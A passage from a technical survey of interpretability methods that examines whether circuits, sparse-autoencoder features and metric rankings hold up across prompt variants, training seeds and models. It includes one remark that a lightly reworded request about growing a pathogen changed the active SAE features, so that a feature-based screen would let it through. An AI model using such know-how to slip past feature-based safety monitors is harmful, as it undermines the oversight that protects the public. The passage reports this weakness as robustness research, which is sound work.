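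2. Check that the model can do each variant. GPT-2 Small got none of the sums right, so there was no arithmetic circuit to look for.
3. Find an explanation on each variant separately, using the same method and settings.
4. Score every explanation on held-out prompts from the other variants as well as its own.
5. For each transfer from variant i to variant j, compute the shortfall:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

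where f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j.

6. Count the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the noise floor.

Both terms in the shortfall use the same prompts, so if variant j is simply hard to explain, its own circuit will also score badly and the shortfall will stay small.

Rai and colleagues estimated each variant's noise floor by bootstrapping. They drew two samples of 200 prompts each, with replacement, from the variant's 200 test prompts and recorded the difference between the circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall was larger than the floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but one variant had a floor of about 122 points because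 the full model scored almost the same as the empty circuit, which makes faithfulness unstable. They excluded the pair that included that variant.

In tests on "Person X" prompts for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on those prompts scored 83%, and the circuit found on ordinary names scored 56%. The 27-point gap is far above the floor of 4.0, so the ordinary-name circuit failed to transfer.

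This floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the circuit search. A second search on new prompts from the same variant would return a somewhat different circuit and score. Repeating step 3 several times per variant and including that variation in the floor would be safer.

### What happened to 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name what one box contains. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. They used EAP-IG to choose the edges in each circuit, which had 5% of the model's edges.

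| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. Both totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs.

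Scores fell most when the question was about a different box. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen's eighth-box circuit (the one found on questions about the eighth box) scored 0.93 on eighth-box questions, while its first-box circuit scored 0.27 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results list 0.80.) Difficulty is unlikely to be the cause, since Qwen answered at least 96% of questions correctly at each of the three box positions for which the paper reports accuracy.

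In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, where the first-box circuit scored 0.80. The rule counts this as a success because the shortfall is negative, although 1.22 is slightly further than 0.80 from the full model's score of 1. The rule can also count a closer match as a failure. On Qwen, the third and eighth positions count as a pair that fails in both directions, but in one direction the score was 0.96 and the variant's own circuit scored 1.08, which is further from 1. A better rule would compare how far each circuit's score is from 1, as MIB's circuit–model distance does.

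Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms, because when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Some of the seven are borderline, with a shortfall in one direction of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3, or 6.4 against 4.7. The most convincing case is the change from names to letters in IOI, where transfer failed in both directions on all three models.

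### One circuit for two mechanisms

A dataset can also involve two mechanisms without anyone noticing. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit in Llama on a dataset they had deliberately made half addition and half entity binding.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
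| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as either of them. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. The mixed circuit is mostly the two circuits joined together, but a researcher who saw only its high faithfulness could easily describe it as one mechanism.

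The result depends on the search method. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured one task. EAP reproduced the original pattern in seven of nine mixtures. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that the problem can happen.

They suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that received most of the attribution, then cluster prompts with similar lists and find one circuit per cluster. This separated the tasks perfectly in all three mixtures. Within tasks, it also put the two variants in different clusters for each of the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, although the researchers had set the number of clusters. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the resulting circuits were, on the whole, no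 more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore suggest where a large difference might lie, but it can't establish whether a small difference is real.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Early work mostly looked for what tasks have in common. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with a circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list, and found that about 78% of the attention heads were the same. Nainani and colleagues later found that GPT-2's IOI circuit was reused on reworded prompts, with some additional input edges. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from both studies that reuse can occur, but that researchers shouldn't assume either reuse or failure in a new setting. It also notes that both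 of its own tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so a shared set of heads may only be turning a result into "yes" or "no".

Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The rule is the same in every condition, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a control mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

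The circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, average accuracy was 0.88 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Edge overlap did suggest that the circuits were specialised, since in all five models two circuits from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands, but the difference was small (38.5% against 36.6% in Pythia-1.4b).

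That last result resolves a concern from the mixed datasets, where one circuit worked on two tasks because it contained both mechanisms. An edge that only one band needs would not appear in three conditions, so the shared edges can't be separate mechanisms, one for each band.

The study also reports that the edges specific to one band help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In every model, the gain from adding these edges equals the entire gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit. The study finds that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing, so the added set probably included all the edges outside the common core, many of which several bands share. The 81% to 97% figure would then be another way of expressing the 0.88 and 0.86.

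The study also swapped residual-stream activations between bands at the position where the model predicts the next word. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. The researchers used the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in two of the models and a late one in the others. By then the activation may already contain the answer, in which case swapping it would transfer the answer however the model had computed it.

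A control experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues gives better support. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six of the transformers, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, although mechanisms in a language model might overlap much more.

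The two studies don't contradict each other, since a rarer word changes the copying task much less than a different box position changes entity binding. In both studies, edge overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. In Rai's data, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred one way. Even circuits found on two halves of the same variant shared only 58%. Pairs that failed both ways overlapped less, at 45%, but still far more than two random circuits of that size, which would share less than 3%.

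The disagreement is over how to interpret a one-way failure. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. By Rai's standard this might count as a one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more edges. Rai's circuits all had the same number of edges, so that explanation doesn't apply to them directly. But a fixed edge limit may still leave out more of what a demanding variant needs, which could explain some of the 86 one-way pairs.

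Four further tests on Rai's variants would help decide:

- **Repeated searches.** Find several circuits for each variant. The loss between variants should be larger than the loss between repeats of the same variant.
- **Larger circuits.** If the shortfall disappears when both circuits get a few more edges, the limit was probably the cause.
- **Selective damage.** Remove the parts of the model that only the first variant's circuit uses, then do the same for the second. Separate mechanisms predict that each removal will harm one variant and spare the other.
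- **Swaps in the middle layers.** Exchange an intermediate result, such as the position of the box, between variants before the model has formed its answer. A shared mechanism should accept the swap.

On present evidence, word frequency doesn't give the copying task separate mechanisms, while names and letters in IOI remain a good candidate for two.

All these comparisons should keep only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component the circuit includes. In Pythia-1.4b, this lenient rule raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.85, enough to make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium was measured on heads, so the edges between them may differ more.

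### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

Test sets often contain prompts that the model gets wrong, another kind of unfamiliar input that researchers overlook. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) splits the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, and measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. A circuit agrees on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for IOI in GPT-2 Small under mean ablation.

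| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 264 edges) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit chooses between two names, and it gives the right one on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 could do the task, but not why GPT-2 sometimes fails. An average over all prompts hides this because GPT-2 gets fewer than 1% of them wrong.

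A circuit can match a model's wrong answers poorly even when wrong answers are common in the prompts used to find it. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of those prompts, but a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another possible explanation is that wrong answers tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For a circuit with 2% of Llama's edges on the same science questions, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. That circuit therefore did poorly on close calls whether the answer was right or wrong. But on IOI, a gap remained for every circuit after matching.

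Adding attention heads to the published IOI circuit can recover some of the missing errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular positions, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. The 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors, and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the gain didn't come only from making the circuit larger or more error-prone. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so average agreement over all the prompts would barely change.

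For each of the 137 recovered errors, the researchers replaced the information the added heads read from the object word with information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. GPT-2's choice between two people apparently depends partly on the object one of them is giving away, a dependence the published circuit leaves out.

If a circuit is meant to explain a model's behaviour, the report should say how often the circuit agrees with the model on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong, and give the number of prompts in each group. A circuit meant only to explain how the model succeeds doesn't need to reproduce its errors, but the claim should then be limited to successes. Reproducing errors is necessary but not sufficient for explaining the model's behaviour, since a circuit could reach the same wrong answers in a different way.

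### Simplified models, attributions and probes

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to match brackets and to complete computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or by replacing similar activations with one cluster. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on inputs that required applying the rules in new combinations. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised, and sometimes it generalised better than the original. The simplified version is a wrong explanation of the network in both cases. In the second, a researcher who examined only the simplified version would credit the network with a cleaner rule than it had learned.

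An attribution method's scores can also rise on new data for reasons unrelated to its attributions. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), Chrysostomou and Aletras trained text classifiers on one dataset and tested attributions on others. In many cases comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rose, although the researchers had expected them to fall. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on two collections of film reviews. Scores for randomly chosen words rose too, and were sometimes higher than those of several attribution methods. One plausible reason is that the classifier is less stable on unfamiliar text, so removing almost any word changes its output more.

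*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the set-up with six pairs of datasets and found the opposite pattern, with higher scores on familiar data in every case except Yelp. Scores therefore don't always change in the same direction on new data. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on new data only if it beats random attributions there. The same baseline also helps when comparing scores across datasets. For example, if a method scores 0.16 on familiar text, where random words score 0.10, and 0.23 on new text, where random words score 0.21, its raw score has risen but its advantage over random words has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.02.

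Measuring a probe's accuracy on new held-out data directly tests whether it generalises. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* did this on eight datasets with altered test examples, and found that plain logistic regression on the activations generalised better than probes on SAE latents. Some test examples were in another language, some had cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two datasets were deliberately difficult versions of grammar and logic tasks. The comparison used one SAE, so another might do better. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents could ignore incidental details of the training text, but readable latents are not in themselves evidence that a probe will transfer.

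### From sampled paraphrases to a guarantee

All of these tests sample new inputs, so a finding that holds for 200 paraphrases may fail on the next. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) try to replace sampling with proof. They study SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

They first measured how much the most active features change when a sentence is reworded. The table gives the overlap (intersection over union) between the top 20 features before and after rewording, averaged over layers.

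| Model | One synonym | Every content word | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means about five. In one example, a small change to a request about growing a pathogen replaced features about pathogens with features about workplace culture. Someone screening requests with these features would have let the changed request through.

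The SAE may not be at fault. The synonyms came from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so some substitutions may have changed the meaning. GPT-2's predicted next word also changed after 21% of the single-word substitutions. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful SAE should have different active features for each.

Ladner and Althoff therefore want to prove that the SAE or transcoder stays close to the model on a whole region of inputs. They call it δ-equivalent to the model at layer k if, for every activation h in a set H_k,

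$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \leq \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \leq \delta$$

depending on whether it is an SAE or a transcoder (TC). The norm is the largest error in any single coordinate. The set is continuous, so no one can test it point by point. A verifier instead passes the entire set through the network at once, enclosing the possible outputs at each step in a slightly larger shape that is easy to compute with. If the final shape lies within δ of zero error, then every point in the set does too.

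The enclosures are too large by some unknown amount, so the smallest δ the verifier can prove is an upper bound on the true worst error. Searching for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound. For the SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven bound was below 1, about the size of the changes that rewording causes in the residual stream. Both bounds grew in later layers. The rise in the lower bound shows that the later SAEs are less accurate, not just harder to verify.

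Training the SAE on layer 6 to keep its worst-case error small reduced the proven bound by about 90%. It also left an average of 13.9 features active, 81% fewer than before. But the verifier could not guarantee that more than two or three of the original sentence's top 20 features would remain after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own instability.

The guarantee does not cover all paraphrases. To build H_k for a later layer, the researchers ran sampled inputs through the model and took the smallest convex region containing the resulting activations, so the activations of a paraphrase they did not sample could fall outside it. The proof also covers only reconstruction and does not show that the features are the right ones.

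Their proposal for closing the first gap is to certify the model block by block:

1. For each word in a sentence, take its embedding and those of its synonyms, and form the region between them. Together, these regions contain every combination of synonyms.
2. Give each block of the model a box of permitted input activations. The first box must contain the regions from step 1.
3. Prove that every input in a block's box leads to an output inside the next block's box.
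4. Prove a small δ for the SAE or transcoder on each box.

If every link holds, the guarantee covers all the synonym combinations at every layer. If a link fails, researchers can give the verifier more time, enlarge the next box, or retrain part of the model to respond less to rewording. Nobody has completed such a chain for a full language model. For the SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2, the region that Ladner and Althoff could verify was about five times too small.

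## Testing whether a finding holds in other models and training runs

A circuit that works on every kind of prompt may still be a chance result of one search on one model. Researchers can check this by rerunning the method on the same model or by looking for the same structure in another model. For claims about metrics, they need to check separately whether a metric ranks methods in the same order on another model.

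| Question | What changes | Statistic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method give the same explanation again? | Prompts, seed or settings | Edge overlap for circuits, matched cosine similarity for SAEs | Random circuits or dictionaries of the same size |
| Does another model have the same structure? | The model | Scores for each component's role, or agreement between activations on the same text | Randomised models, mismatched texts |
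| Does a metric rank methods the same way? | The model or dataset | Rank correlation | Repeated runs on one model |

### Rerunning a circuit search

1. Choose one thing to vary, such as the prompts or a setting, and keep everything else the same.
2. Repeat the whole search, including any step that sets the circuit's size.
3. Compare every pair of circuits and report the average and the spread. Four runs give six pairs, but each run appears in three of them, so these are not six independent measurements.
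4. Compute the overlap of random circuits of the same size.
5. Report how well each circuit matches the model, because two bad circuits can differ for uninteresting reasons.

The usual measure of edge overlap is the Jaccard index J, or intersection over union. Two circuits with the same number of edges share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of them, so an index of 0.56 means that they share 72%.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuits found with EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are", for example).

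| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to new wording than to sampling noise. But two fresh datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size, so part of the gap may be due to something else, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrase average also excludes subject-verb agreement.

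Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges, while another, which took the median score over prompts instead of the sum and used a different replacement value, found 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the model about equally often (on 19% and 20% of prompts). On IOI the lowest index was 0.071, but those circuits had fewer than ten edges and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so their lack of overlap is weak evidence about how Llama does the task.

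Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

A better approximation can therefore help. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each of its K steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how far the edge's activation moves in that step:

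$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here aᵏ is the activation after k steps and g_k is the gradient at that point. If the activation changes only in the last step, CEAP uses only the gradient there, while EAP-IG also counts gradients from steps in which the activation didn't change. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts per task and compared the circuits found in each. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, at similar faithfulness. They compared circuits separately for each sentence template because models often use different circuits for different templates. Otherwise, differences caused by the mix of templates in each sample could be mistaken for noise in the search.

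Adding prompts can help separate sampling noise from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. If the overlap keeps rising with more prompts, noise was at least part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and their own average is well below that.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

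SAE latents have no fixed order, so researchers have to match the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average cosine similarity:

$$\text{matched cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where d_i and d′_j are the latents' decoder directions. *PhysSAE* reports the same quantity for two random Gaussian dictionaries as a reference. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, a latent's closest match in a random dictionary would have a cosine of only about 0.14. This is an easy null to beat, since real activations do not fill the space evenly.

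Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the same Pythia-160M data in the same order but from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

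Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A high description score is therefore not evidence that a latent will reappear after retraining.

With more seeds, researchers can estimate the stability of each latent separately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the other 95. They compared only decoder directions and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones,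 even when they removed four times as many unstable latents.

The unstable latents of different SAEs also lay in much the same subspace. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently, and each latent reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Some unstable latents may therefore be different descriptions of the same stable structure.

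Stability also passed the random-network test that description scores fail. For SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed.

The results depend on the matching rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts only latents that are each other's closest match, and reports the match rate at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions are barely aligned, which changes the denominator of the match rate. A report should state the threshold, whether the matching was one-to-one, and which latents it left out.

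### When matching directions behave differently

Two latents can point the same way but activate on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that activations often vary between runs even where the dictionaries look fairly stable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested what matched latents do. Li removed a latent from an image encoder, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

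$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where δ and δ′ are the two changes and the sums run over images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

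A cheaper check compares only what the two latents add at the edited layer. The error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the activations and r is the ratio of their sizes. With the same limit of 0.25, this check disagreed with the output test on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair at the usual threshold of c = 0.7 fails this check even if the latents activate on exactly the same inputs. Anyone who plans to ablate "the same" latent in a retrained SAE needs a much stricter threshold, or Li's output test.

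### Whether consistency should be a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that every SAE study should report a consistency score. Without consistency, other teams can't replicate a circuit built from latents, and researchers must describe every latent again after each training run. Song and colleagues also argue that steering and unlearning already assume stable latents.

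They regard the low figures as partly avoidable. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80 on their score, which is the matched cosine with signs ignored. This does not mean that 80% of the latents were shared, and it is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each design's settings for high consistency over the same runs. But the score tracks meaning. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions at 8.28 out of 10 for the most similar directions and 1.71 for the least. Common latents were also more consistent, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest. New training methods may raise the scores further. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) solves for the best sparse coefficients for each sample before every dictionary update, and reports better consistency than existing SAEs on vision and language models.

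Paulo and Belrose instead conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and that there may be many such decompositions. An experiment by Song and colleagues gives this some support. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, its directions matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two training runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Each run had found good directions but used its spare latents differently, so the low consistency did not mean that either SAE was wrong.

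How much consistency matters depends on the claim. A company that uses one fixed SAE to flag dangerous requests needs that SAE to be reliable, but it doesn't matter if another seed produces a different dictionary. A claim that a latent is one of the model's own units is harder to defend if the latent disappears when the SAE is retrained. Song and colleagues accept exploratory work on single runs, but ask for stability measurements when the claim concerns causes or safety.

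### The same algorithm in different heads

Researchers can't use edge overlap to compare circuits in two separately trained models, because a component such as head 6 of layer 9 in one model has no natural counterpart in the other. They have to compare what the components do instead.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

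1. Confirm that the model can do the task at that checkpoint.
2. Use EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.
3. Score every head in the circuit for known roles, such as copying a name it attends to (a name-mover head) or continuing a sequence like "Thursday, Friday" (a successor head).
4. Patch paths between components to confirm that heads with these roles contribute to the task.
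5. Compare the roles, and how they connect, across checkpoints and models.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of very different sizes, at about the time the models learned indirect object identification (IOI) or just before. Larger models had larger circuits. Later in training, individual heads lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm for IOI stayed the same. A claim about the algorithm can therefore transfer even when a claim about particular heads does not. For example, if a developer identified a name-mover head at an early checkpoint and disabled it in the finished model, this might have no effect.

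Even heads that play the same role in two models can affect performance differently. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit they suppress the correct name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

The evidence covers four simple tasks and one family of models. The heads are scored for roles already known from earlier work, which makes a familiar algorithm easier to find than a new one. The early checkpoints are still a useful null model because they show that role scores are not high in every network with this architecture.

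### Features shared between models

Direct cosine similarity also fails between models. McCann's Pythia copies differed by what looked like a random rotation, and models of different widths have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and correlate the activations of their latents, or translate the activations into a common space before comparing them.

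*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes the second approach. It trains a single SAE with 32,768 latents on the translated activations of four language models, without labels for which model each activation came from. When two of the models were given the same text, the Jaccard index of their 32 most active latents was between 0.591 and 0.614, which means about 24 of the 32 were the same. For pairs that included OLMo, a model not used to train the SAE, the index was between 0.602 and 0.613.

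Two random sets of 32 latents drawn from 32,768 would share about 0.03 latents on average (32²/32,768), for an index of about 0.0005. This baseline is too low because some latents are active far more often than others. A fairer baseline would compare the first model's latents on one text with the second model's latents on another text of the same kind. Fitting an adapter to a randomised model would also help, since latents for single words might match even there. The adapters may also create part of the agreement.

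The result is good evidence that one dictionary can describe different models' activations. It does not establish whether the models use the dictionary's latents in the same way. Researchers could adapt Li's test to check this by ablating a latent in each model and comparing the effects on the models' predictions.

### Whether metric rankings transfer

To test a ranking, a researcher scores the same n methods on two models with the same metric and settings, ranks them on each, and computes Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

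$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between method i's two ranks. The result should be compared with the correlation between repeated runs on one model, since a ranking that changes with the seed can't transfer.

The MIB scores for IOI show that method rankings can change considerably between models. When the five methods in the earlier table are ranked by CMD, the correlation between the GPT-2 Small and Qwen rankings is 0.22. Without the random baseline, which came last on both models, it is −0.77, so including an obviously bad baseline can make rankings look more transferable than they are. Exact edge patching fell from first of the remaining four methods on GPT-2 Small to last on Qwen, so anyone who chose a method for Qwen from the GPT-2 results would have chosen badly. However, four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and three of them tied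 on GPT-2 Small.

Rankings of SAE designs by consistency also differ between studies. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity, although the TopK SAE reconstructed activations better. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent. But on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. The studies used different settings and matching rules as well as different models, so the model may not be why the rankings differ.

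*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three feature-attribution methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, on 32 datasets and three families of model, including logistic regression and random forests. It used five metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution, and did not always follow the model's accuracy. A faithfulness score from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the score on another, but the methods' ranking could stay the same even if every score changed.

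With only three methods, two unrelated rankings have a one in six chance of being identical. Two model families should therefore agree on about five of 32 datasets by chance, and agreement on ten or more would be significant (p ≈ 0.03) if the datasets were independent. The study also doesn't include neural networks, so it can't show whether rankings transfer between, for example, a convolutional network and a transformer.

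Different metrics may disagree even on one model. Chanin compared the SAE rankings produced by many pairs of metrics and found an average rank correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs had very different designs, but only 0.08 when they were variants of one design. Researchers who compare close variants should check that their ranking is repeatable before testing whether it transfers.

### When an artefact replicates

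Two results can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement between runs or models rules out only some accidents. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a team that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with good results, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, which probably inflated the matches. In the extreme case, two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would have a matched cosine of exactly 1, whatever they were trained on.

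Shared data can also make a false finding appear in several models. A probe meant to detect the sentiment of reviews may instead detect their length in every model tested on them. Metrics can also be biased towards particular methods. One of the metrics used by Pereira and colleagues removes features in order of importance, and feature ablation assigns importance by removing features. If feature ablation came first on that metric for every model, this similarity might be the reason.

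A replication is stronger evidence when the two runs have less in common. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed only the SAE's initial weights and kept the data and its order the same, so neither study tested the effect of new training text. To test whether a match is an artefact of something the runs share, researchers can change the seed, the corpus and the tokenizer one at a time, and run the same comparison on randomised copies of both models.
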